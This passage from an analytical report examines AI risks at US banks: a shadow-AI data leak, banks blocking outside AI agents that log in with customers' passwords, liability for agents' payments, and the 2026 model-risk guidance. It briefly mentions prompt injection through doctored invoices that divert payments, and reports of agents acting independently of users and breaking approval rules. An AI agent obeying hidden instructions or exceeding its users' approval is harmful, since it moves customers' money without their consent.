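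A settlement at another small bank gives a rough idea of what such claims cost. Orrick's *Community bank reaches $2.4M agreement in 2023 data breach class action* (2026) describes a family-owned Nebraska bank's proposed $2.4 million settlement with more than 200,000 people. That is less than $12 each, before the costs of notifying people and running the settlement. If 50,000 of Community Bank's customers settled for $12 each, the bank would pay $600,000, about an eighth of the company's profit for 2025. The Nebraska settlement came nearly three years after the breach, by which time the managers responsible could easily have changed jobs.

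### What US firms have to disclose

The case became public because of a 2023 SEC rule, which *Community Bank* (Zeller, 2026) discusses from the viewpoint of a security vendor's lawyer. Under the rule, which added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, a listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. CB Financial Services took two days to decide and filed on the second business day after that, ahead of its 13 May deadline.

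Item 1.05 requires a company to disclose the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company. It does not specifically require the number of people affected, the name of the software or the root cause. A company can therefore comply while omitting most of what another bank would need to know to avoid the same mistake.

Banks must also tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. Here too, the period starts when the bank decides that an incident qualifies. The main test is whether the incident has materially disrupted the bank's services or an important line of business, or is reasonably likely to. Community Bank reported no disruption, so it may not have owed this notice. Supervisory guidance from 2005 also calls on banks to tell their supervisors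 promptly about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. Neither kind of notice is public. Regulators have said that they will tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, but Pape points out that nobody can enforce that promise.

The 36-hour rule does not cover insurers. Many states instead require them to notify the state's insurance commissioner of certain incidents within 72 hours, under laws based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state supervisors' association.

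Many AI failures at banks would trigger neither an Item 1.05 filing nor a 36-hour notice. The examples below are hypothetical, and whether each would require either one would depend on the details.

| Failure | Item 1.05 filing | 36-hour notice | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of a small listed bank uploads most customers' Social Security numbers | Probably | Probably not | The basic facts, within days |
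| An employee of an unlisted bank does the same | No | Probably not | Whatever appears in customers' letters and state notices |
| An assistant misstates a fee to thousands of customers | No | No | Nothing, unless customers complain publicly |
| Instructions hidden in invoices divert $1 million at a very large bank | Probably not | Probably not | Little, unless victims sue |
| A tester finds that an agent can read any customer's account, and the bank fixes it | No | No | Nothing |
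| An agent's error stops a bank's payments for a day | Possibly | Yes | That payments stopped, but perhaps not why |

The materiality test also makes incidents at small listed banks more visible than similar ones at large banks. A leak affecting 20,000 people could involve a large share of a small bank's customers, but it would involve about 0.025 per cent of JPMorgan's consumer customers. Sensitive data may make even a small leak material, but the larger bank could much more easily argue that investors did not need to know.

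State notices fill part of the gap, though they can be vague about causes. In a 2023 notice to the Maine Attorney General, First National Bank of Pennsylvania reported a breach that affected 26,225 people, two of them in Maine, and described it only as "inadvertent disclosure". A bank could use the same words whether an employee put customer records into an AI tool or emailed them to the wrong address. In a 2026 notice to the same office, Bank3 reported a hacking incident and left the number of people affected blank. A researcher who searched such notices for AI failures would miss any that the bank had described in general terms.

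Public databases can have the opposite problem. OECD's *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application*, an entry in the incident monitor that Deloitte used, counts the case as an AI incident. Its AI-generated description gives the system's task as "content generation", though the bank has not said what the application did. There is also no sign that the AI malfunctioned, and it may have worked as its vendor intended on data that the employee should not have given it.

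### Other failures at banks

First-hand accounts of data leaks through banks' own AI tools are rare. The South Korean breaches are better documented, but outside attackers caused them.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August and publicly admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether it still needed those jobs. The bank had evidently overestimated how much of the staff's work the bot could do. This is a better example of haste than the Community Bank case, but it concerned staffing and exposed no customer data.

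In hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, a customer accuses the same bank of misusing ChatGPT by sending it the name of the customer's business while dealing with a customer matter. The account gives one side of a dispute and does not establish what the bank did. If it is accurate, the matter became public only because the customer noticed and wrote about it.

### Pressure to move fast, and the risk of moving slowly

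Community Bank's incident provides little direct evidence that competition weakens security review. The bank had not authorised the application, so there was no sign that it had cut an approval process short to beat a rival.

Competition might still have contributed indirectly. CB Financial Services said in its annual report that it faced "intense competition", including from rivals with far greater resources, and that it expected technological change to increase that competition. Quartr's summary of its first-quarter results says the company continued to focus on upgrading technology and improving efficiency. An employee who felt pressure to work faster might well have tried an AI tool. But almost any bank could have made similar statements, and Community Bank was not obviously short of staff, since its full-time workforce grew from 160 to 172 during 2025. The bank's internal records might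 show whether the employee had a deadline or an unusual workload.

The bank may also have failed to fix a known security gap. In March CB Financial Services said its cybersecurity work aimed to minimise the impact of "external threats". It listed improper actions by employees among its operational risks, but did not mention AI in its risk factors. By then shadow AI was a well-known danger. If the bank knew that staff could reach unapproved AI tools and did nothing, it had taken on security debt. Limited time or expertise could explain this as well as competition could. The bank may instead have blocked such tools, and the employee found a way around the block.

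Banks may also create risk by approving AI tools too slowly. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* attributes shadow AI to employees looking for a shortcut, and an employee is more likely to take one if the bank offers no good alternative. JPMorgan restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in early 2023 and did not offer LLM Suite widely until 2024. Some employees may have turned to unapproved tools while they waited.

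Small banks may wait longer for AI features. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk. A small bank might wait months for its usual vendor to offer a suitable AI feature, while an employee can open a consumer AI tool in a minute.

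A slow review of a safer AI tool can leave employees putting customer data into unapproved ones for longer. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 200 employees, and one in ten puts customer data into an unapproved tool once a week. That makes 20 uploads a week. If the bank takes 12 weeks to approve a safer tool, employees will make 240 uploads in the meantime. If it takes a year, they will make 1,040. The longer review therefore allows 800 more uploads, assuming everyone would have switched to the approved tool. If only half would have switched, the difference falls to 400.

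Those 40 extra weeks could be worthwhile if the reviewers used them to find a flaw that would have exposed every customer's data, but not if the request spent most of that time in a queue. The bank could reduce both risks by quickly approving a tool for work without customer data and reviewing more sensitive uses separately. This might not have prevented Community Bank's incident, though, because the employee was using customer data. Community Bank would have needed either a tool that could handle such data safely or a way to stop the upload.

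### Controls on shadow AI

Wilson Sonsini recommends that companies maintain a list of approved vendors, restrict or monitor access to consumer AI tools, use software that detects sensitive data leaving the company, and train their staff. It cites no tests of how well these measures work. Community Bank's experience is not a good test either, because its March report described staff training and systems to "monitor, block and prevent suspicious activity" but did not say whether any of this covered AI tools.

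The simplest control is to block a list of AI websites on the bank's computers, which should prevent most casual use. Technical staff can confirm that the block works on those computers, but not that employees have stopped using the tools, since someone can still photograph a screen with a personal phone and upload the picture. The bank also has to keep adding new websites to the list, and the block will not stop AI features added in updates to software the bank already uses.

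Data-loss monitoring software scans outgoing messages and uploads, then blocks anything that looks sensitive or alerts the security staff. Social Security numbers suit this method because they have nine digits and usually follow a standard pattern. The software could miss them in a scanned image or an encrypted connection that it can't read.

False alarms limit how strict the monitoring can be. If each of Community Bank's 172 employees sent 50 items a day, the software would scan 8,600. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 86 mistaken alerts a day, enough that a small security team would start ignoring them. The bank could instead block only items that contain at least 20 Social Security numbers. This rule would miss an employee who pasted in one customer's record, but it would have a good chance of stopping a large upload. CB Financial Services cited the volume of data in its filing,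 so the rule might have helped if it covered the route the employee used.

Training probably helps less than banks hope, judging by research on phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick employees into giving up passwords or clicking harmful links. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Training on AI tools might work better, because employees choose to upload the data and may not know that the bank forbids it. A short rule, such as "never put a customer's name or number into an outside AI tool", would help those employees, but it would do less for those who know the rule and are rushing to meet a deadline.

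Offering staff an approved AI tool could reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones. Multimodal reasonably argues that banks should make approved tools easier to use than unapproved ones, but it does not test whether this reduces shadow AI. A bank with several branches could test this cheaply by giving the tool to half of them first and comparing how often computers in each group tried to reach unapproved AI websites. If attempts fell only in the branches with the tool, the bank would have good evidence that slow approval had been part of the problem. It would still need an anonymous staff survey to learn about AI use on personal phones, which its network records do not cover.

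## Outside AI agents that log in to customers' accounts

An employee at Community Bank shared customers' data with an AI tool the bank had not approved. In autumn 2026, customers of much larger banks began using unapproved AI tools with their own accounts. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, and OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the startup Instinct were also moving into consumer finance. These agents carry out tasks through accounts their users connect, and some users gave the agents their bank passwords.

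On 13 October, Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokesperson said the bank blocks any agent it detects using a customer's login details. The bank still supports data sharing through "open banking" providers, companies that pass account data to other apps with the customer's permission. Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to read balances, transactions and investment holdings. A JPMorgan customer should therefore still be able to share a balance with Muse, but Muse is not allowed to log in as the customer or move the money.

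### Which firms block agents and which admit them

Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab took much the same position within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents. Some other firms let agents do more.

| Firm | What an outside agent can do through an approved connection |
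|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Read data that the customer shares through an open banking provider |
| Citigroup | Read limited data through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Read balances |
| Charles Schwab | Read balances and research, and trade for some clients, but not move money |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Analyse a portfolio and place trades that the customer approves, but not make payments or withdrawals |
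| Robinhood | Trade shares and make credit card purchases without separate approval for each |

Mills also reported, on 22 October, that major banks had found unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills relied on unnamed sources and did not say how many cases there were or give an example of a customer losing money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

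There is better evidence that customers share passwords with agents than that agents disobey customers. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that many cases simply involved customers giving an agent their login details. Disobedience is harder to assess because a bank sees what an agent does in the account but not what the customer told it to do. Mills's sources said that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity.

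Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular agent might try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few for a broker of Schwab's size, and Wurster concluded that not many clients want to give agents their passwords. But Schwab can count only the attempts it detects, so the number would also be low if most agents got through unnoticed.

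Meta would not tell Hong whether Muse could still help with money if more banks blocked it. The company said it was developing "Poppy", a standard that would let an agent identify itself to a business and show that it was acting for a customer. Meta is building it with Sierra, which makes customer-service AI. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official method of access, presumably Poppy.

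### Shared passwords and access tokens

Suppose a customer asks an agent to check whether there is enough money in the account to pay a plumber, and gives it the password. The agent uses the password to log in to the bank's website. If the bank sends a one-time code to confirm the login, the customer can pass that on too, or the agent can find it in an email account that the customer has already connected. The agent needs only to read the balance, but it can now do anything the customer can, including viewing years of transactions, adding a payee and sending money.

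The bank has no record that the customer agreed to let the agent use the account. A thief with a stolen password would log in the same way, so the bank cannot easily tell consent from misuse. The bank also cannot let the agent read the balance but block it from making payments, because it doesn't know which logins come from agents. If the customer changes their mind, deleting the agent's app may not delete its copy of the password. To be safe, the customer has to change the password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it.

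A bank can look for signs of automation, such as very fast clicks or a connection from a data centre. These signs are less useful when the agent works through the customer's own browser at home. False alarms are also a problem because agents are rare. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a week, 1,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the agent logins but also flags 0.1 per cent of the logins by people. It would block 900 logins by agents and about 10,000 by people, so people would account for more than nine in ten blocked logins. The bank could ask for an extra check instead of refusing the login, but an agent might pass it with the customer's help.

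An access token avoids much of this, because the bank can make this kind of digital key work for some purposes only. The process usually goes as follows:

1. The customer chooses the bank in the agent's app, which sends them to the bank's own login page.
2. The customer logs in there, so the agent never receives the password.
3. The bank names the company asking for access and lists what it wants, for example the balance of one account for 90 days.
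4. If the customer agrees, the bank issues a token with those limits. The token may go to a company such as Plaid, which then passes the data to the agent.
5. The agent's requests arrive with the token, and the bank refuses any that exceed the limits.
6. The customer can cancel the token at the bank without changing the password or disturbing other apps.

In the plumber example, the agent could read the balance, but the bank would reject an attempt to send money. The bank would also record which company's agent made each request, which would help it investigate a complaint. If the agent's maker suffered a breach, the bank could cancel all of that company's tokens at once.

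Tokens can also be stolen, and a thief can use one until it expires or someone cancels it, which is why Opet worried about them in his letter to suppliers. A token that allows payments shows that the customer connected the agent, but not that they wanted a particular payment, so an agent misled by prompt injection would still have a valid token. For payments, the bank would still need the limits and confirmation screens it would use for its own assistant.

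Schwab has chosen a controlled connection of this general type, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a trial in which traders connect one AI model, while Schwab keeps control of the login and does not let the model move clients' funds. MCP alone does not make a connection safe, because a server that offered an agent every account function would be nearly as dangerous as a shared password.

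### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Banks also care about how an agent logs in because it affects who bears any losses. In the United States, the main rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and limits what customers can lose to unauthorised transfers. Customers who report a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft lose at most $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and customers who wait more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement may bear the full cost of any unauthorised transfers made after those 60 days.

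Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. The definition generally excludes transfers by a person the customer gave a means of access, such as a password, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds the customer's instructions. If a customer gives her brother her password so he can pay a $300 bill and he sends $3,000, the bank doesn't have to refund the difference.

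Banks can argue that giving a password to an agent is like giving it to the brother. Beliūnas describes Regulation E as turning a shared password into a "liability transfer" from the bank to the customer. The argument is plausible but not certain, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. The customer could still easily lose. A customer who gave the password to Meta gave it to an organisation. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer and nobody else receives the password, the bank can say that the customer made the payment with a piece of software.

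The customer has a stronger claim if criminals steal the password from the agent's maker and empty the account. The customer never gave the criminals access, so the usual limits on the customer's liability should apply, and the customer's carelessness does not remove them. According to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, Citigroup changed its terms in November to treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked and the login details have leaked. A contract cannot waive the rights that the 1978 Act gives consumers, so the new terms cannot shift a loss that the law places on the bank, though they may discourage customers from claiming.

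Payments caused by prompt injection are harder to classify. If a doctored invoice leads the agent to pay a criminal, the bank can argue that the agent used a password the customer had supplied, while the customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer through fraud and without authority. The Act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, but courts would have to decide whether a correct password is enough proof when an agent entered it. Lawyers expect such payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

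Wells Fargo added a section on agents to its online terms on 24 November. The section treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The terms also cover business banking, where customers have less protection because Regulation E applies only to consumers. Regulation E also generally excludes purchases of securities, so a Robinhood customer whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to rely on other law or on the broker's terms.

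The agent's maker could also have to pay, because Regulation E can apply to a company that doesn't hold the customer's account if the company issues its own means of access to it and has no agreement with the bank. Whether an agent meets those conditions depends on how it works. No federal law comprehensively divides losses between an agent's developer, the firm that deploys it and the user, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that AI labs should not receive immunity. Bank of America is writing its own liability rules with agent developers, and some regulators think new law may be necessary.

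The banks' new terms put responsibility on the party least able to prevent a loss. A customer can choose a reputable agent and watch the account, but only the agent's maker can make it harder to mislead, and only the bank can require confirmation before a payment leaves. If customers bear the losses, both companies have less reason to pay for those controls. The same problem arose in the two-bank game, where a bank rushed if enough of the damage fell on others. The banks can reply that they never invited the agents and should not have to cover losses caused by products they cannot inspect.

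### How far data rights oblige banks to admit agents

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their account information in electronic form, subject to rules written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress meant "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another, but a company that runs an AI agent could argue that it qualifies.

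In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have required banks with more than $850 million in assets to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. Those companies could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service the customer wanted, and had to renew the customer's permission every year. Banks could refuse access for reasonable security reasons. The rule also required the banks to give these companies a separate connection that did not rely on the customer's password, so it gave no support to an agent that logs in as the customer.

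A group of bankers sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule, and in 2025 the bureau decided to rewrite it. The bureau reopened several questions, including who counts as a consumer's representative. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule until it finished reconsidering it. That left data sharing largely dependent on contracts between banks and data companies.

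Even the 2024 rule would not have required JPMorgan to let Muse send money from a customer's account, because it covered access to information and not the power to act on an account. That information did include the details a company needs to start a payment, such as account and routing numbers, so an authorised company might have collected money through the ordinary bank transfer system without entering the bank's app. A bank that blocks password logins but shares data by token is therefore following that rule's approach. It would have a weaker case if it refused to share data with any AI agent, or charged more than any agent's operator could afford.

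### Whether the banks are protecting customers or deposits

The banks have a good security argument. Rupawalla's tests in simulated banks showed that agents break approval rules even when nobody attacks them. An agent with a password is limited only by the controls its maker built. Dimon pointed out that there could be thousands of different agents. A bank could test a few, but not every version of every one. If a payment went wrong, the customer would probably call the bank first. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

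But an agent that moved money well could also cost the banks a great deal. US checking accounts pay 0.1 per cent interest on average, while some other accounts pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. A customer with $10,000 idle in a checking account could earn $320 to $490 more a year by moving it. Many people never get round to this, but an agent could do it automatically. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that widespread use of such agents could drain the cheap deposits that banks use to make loans.

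JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports that paying 3 per cent on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is an extreme case, because customers need some of the money to pay bills and businesses may hold a large part of it. Paying 3 per cent on only a tenth would cost about $4.7 billion a year, which is still enough to give the banks a commercial reason to keep agents out.

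US lenders have raised the deposit threat with regulators, but Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the concern completely overblown and said that customers who want a higher rate can already move their money online in minutes. If he is right, banks have little commercial reason to block agents, which makes the security explanation more convincing. But customers have left $1.6 trillion where it is even though they have long been able to move it, so the effort of moving it, or of remembering to, may matter more than he suggests.

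Banks are also building products that would compete with outside agents. JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, a "sweep" service that moves idle cash automatically, and Schwab is promoting an AI assistant called Charley. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several large banks tightened their terms on outside agents while building assistants of their own. A bank has good reason to put more trust in its own assistant, which it can inspect and fix. The bank would also profit from being the only company able to offer one.

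Banks could also make money by charging for access. In 2025 JPMorgan told data companies that it would start charging them for customers' data. Financial technology firms accused it of trying to stifle competition, but later that year Plaid agreed to pay. Beliūnas had predicted that large banks would block unidentified agents, build their own agents and later sell access, and believes they are now negotiating those sales. Some companies outside banking also restrict agents. Delta no longer lets agents book flights, and Yelp admits only agents whose providers pay, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026). Neither company has deposits to protect, but both may want to keep dealing with customers directly.

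Security and protection from competition are probably both motives, and the password ban serves both, so it doesn't show which matters more. A better test would be whether a bank lets an outside agent with a limited token prepare a transfer to a rival bank for the customer to approve on the bank's own screen. This would remove most security objections, since the customer can already make the same transfer by hand. If the bank still refused, or allowed only transfers between accounts held at that bank, protection from competition would be the more likely reason.

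### What it costs to refuse

The bans show that banks can turn down a fashionable AI product for security reasons, at least when it is another company's product. They are weaker evidence that banks can resist competitive pressure in general. In the two-bank game, a bank that reviewed its product while its rival rushed lost customers. A bank that blocks Muse may lose very few, because most of its large rivals block it too and, if Wurster is right, hardly anyone wants to use it this way. The bank may even keep deposits it would otherwise have lost.

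Investors do not seem to have opposed Schwab's decision to block agents. Schwab's shares fell more than 6 per cent in one session on fears about Muse, according to Cohen, and the broker later confirmed that it was blocking agents. Investors were worried that agents would take business from Schwab, and a block makes that harder. Delaying Charley would be much better evidence that Schwab was resisting pressure, because it would be giving up something its shareholders wanted.

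The bans also hurt customers. They lose any interest a reliable agent would have earned, and people who find banking websites difficult lose help with using them. Some will keep sharing their passwords with agents that the bank doesn't detect, and the new terms make it harder for them to recover their money. An approved connection would reduce that risk, so a bank that takes years to build one is leaving a known weakness in place. PYMNTS found that 37 per cent of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. These users are unusually keen, and many may only ask for advice, but a bank would lose them first if Robinhood's approach proved popular.

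In that case the bans would become expensive, and banks would have to decide how quickly to let agents in. Schwab already plans to add more clients and AI models to its trial in the coming months. It will need to test each model separately against attacks, and it will have less time for this if its clients start leaving for a broker that allows their agents.

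## The 2026 US guidance on model risk, which leaves out generative and agentic AI

Banks that keep outside agents away from customers' accounts still have to test the AI in their own products. For 15 years, US banks based their model testing on guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. How much that matters depends on how well the old method would have worked for a product built on an LLM.

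### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call "SR 11-7", defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can include a person's judgement, as long as the output is quantitative. A typical model is a credit scorecard, which gives an applicant points for facts such as income and missed payments and uses the total to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

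It is less clear whether the definition covers an LLM that drafts replies to customers' complaints. The LLM calculates probabilities to choose each word, but it produces a letter rather than an estimate. The definition would fit much better if the bank used the same LLM to rate each complaint's severity from 1 to 10. The agencies said in a footnote that more qualitative approaches outside the definition should still be subject to "a rigorous control process", so a cautious bank had reason to test the complaint drafter whether or not it counted as a model.

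The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives. A scorecard specialist who has never tested an LLM may lack competence, and a junior analyst who can be overruled by the head of customer service lacks influence.

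The agencies also warned banks not to rely on a model's users to find its faults, because people seldom challenge a result that benefits them. If the complaint drafter lets a team answer letters twice as fast, the team's manager has little reason to look for mistakes.

When validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or restrict it very tightly, until it had fixed them. Staff could grant temporary exceptions to validation, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use. A bank could therefore release a model before it finished validation, but it was supposed to know when it would finish.

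### Validating a scorecard and an LLM

SR 11-7 divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. All three suit a scorecard well.

Validators assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the model's design makes sense. Suppose a credit scorecard deducts 60 points for a missed payment in the past year. The validator can ask why it deducts 60 and not 30, examine the loans used to set that number, and check whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants. The validator can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how the result changes. If an applicant's income rises by 5 per cent and the estimated chance of default rises too, the scorecard probably has a fault.

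The complaint drafter is much harder to examine in this way. An LLM has billions of numerical settings, and a validator cannot identify the one that makes it offer a refund. The vendor may also keep its training data secret. SR 11-7 allowed for such secrecy by telling banks to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they could not see the code.

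Both techniques work on an LLM with some adaptation. For sensitivity analysis, the validator can change "you charged me twice" to "the same payment came out two times" and check that the draft offers the same remedy. For benchmarking, the bank can compare the drafts with replies from experienced staff or from another LLM. The agencies warned that a close match with a benchmark can create false comfort, which is especially relevant when comparing LLMs because both may have learned the same mistake from the same text. These tests show how the drafter handles the complaints tested, but not why, so the bank knows less about how it will handle an unusual one.

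Ongoing monitoring shows whether a model still works as customers and products change. For a scorecard, the bank tracks how often loan officers overrule it, because frequent overrides suggest it needs revision. The nearest equivalent for the complaint drafter is how often staff rewrite its drafts. If they rewrite 10 per cent in January and 30 per cent in June, something has gone wrong. A fall to 2 per cent would be harder to interpret, since the drafts may have improved or the staff may have stopped reading them. The bank could find out by adding drafts with deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

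SR 11-7 also called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change. If an LLM's vendor releases a new version every four months, a bank that relied on the annual review could miss two versions between reviews. Validating material changes would catch them if the vendor announces each change and the bank treats it as material.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what later happened. Suppose the scorecard gives 5,000 borrowers each a 2 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and the total will usually fall between 80 and 120 if borrowers default independently of one another. If 140 default, the validator has to find out whether the scorecard was wrong or a recession hit many borrowers at once.

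A bank cannot tell from later events whether a letter was correct, because a customer who doesn't write back may be satisfied or may have given up. It therefore needs people to grade a sample of drafts against the facts of each case and the bank's rules. If they find serious errors in 12 of 400 drafts, the measured error rate is 3 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 1.7 and 5.2 per cent. If the graders also overlook one error in five, the best estimate rises to 3.75 per cent. At 200,000 letters a year, the staff who check the drafts would face 7,500 with serious errors.

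The old method would therefore have been useful for an LLM, though it would have taken more human work and left more uncertainty. Conceptual soundness fitted LLMs worst. Monitoring and outcomes analysis needed new measurements, and effective challenge could stay almost the same.

### What the agencies changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

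The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* differs from its predecessor in several ways that affect testing.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
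| Banks concerned | Banks of all sizes, with less work for those that use few models | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Harm considered | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Possible with extra controls if a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation | Possible with extra controls in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need" |
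| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies say that the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion figure if it has many complex models or unusual activities. A bank as small as Community Bank would normally fall far below that figure. The figure makes no difference for LLMs, because the agencies exclude generative AI at banks of every size.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They had already confirmed in 2021 regulations, cited in a footnote to that sentence, that guidance does not bind banks. In the same footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

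The phrase about an urgent business need is the most relevant to competitive pressure. The agencies do not define it, so a manager could argue that a rival's launch qualifies. Under the guidance, a bank that uses a model early should pay more attention to its limitations, tell the people concerned, and consider controls such as limits on use. SR 11-7 also allowed exceptions, but its example of why a bank might be unable to validate a model in time was a shortage of data. The new wording makes it harder for a validator to argue for delaying a launch.

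That passage does not formally apply to LLMs, but it could still influence how banks test them, because a bank that extends its ordinary model policy to generative AI will probably extend the exceptions too. In their introduction, the agencies say that competition has driven banks to innovate and that models are essential to staying competitive. They do not discuss whether competition leads banks to test models less.

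The narrower idea of harm also matters for a product that writes to customers. If the complaint drafter wrongly tells people they have missed a deadline, some will drop valid claims and the bank will save money. Under the new definition, that would count as model risk only if it eventually cost the bank something, for example in compensation. Reputation had already become less important to supervisors. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would remove reputational risk from its examination programmes, according to a notice on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied SR 11-7.

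### The footnote on generative AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of "appropriate governance and controls" for anything the guidance does not cover. The OCC states the exclusion twice in its covering bulletin but omits this qualification both times. Someone who read only the bulletin could conclude that the agencies expect no governance or controls for these models. Even the full footnote is less demanding than the one in SR 11-7, which called for a rigorous control process.

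The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. For example, a machine-learning system that estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent counts as a model because it is neither generative nor agentic.

An LLM can also come under the guidance indirectly. Suppose a bank uses one to read payslips and pass each applicant's monthly income to the scorecard. The scorecard is a model, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. If the LLM mistakes an annual bonus for monthly pay, the scorecard will underestimate the chance of default even though its formula is sound, so validators have good reason to check the LLM's readings against a sample of payslips. The guidance does not cover the complaint drafter, because it passes nothing to a model.

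In April the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a public consultation that supervisors often hold before drafting guidance, on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post from an open-source software group for finance, treats the exclusion as an opening for that consultation rather than a retreat. On 9 July the request was still only "planned", according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article by a consultancy. There is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since, and only its broad subjects are known.

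Two other consultations are easy to mistake for the promised request on AI. In 2021, before the current generation of LLM products, the FDIC and four other agencies asked how financial firms used AI, how they controlled it and what difficulties they had. In November 2026 four agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That proposal could affect banks that rent an LLM from a vendor.

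### Did the old method slow banks down?

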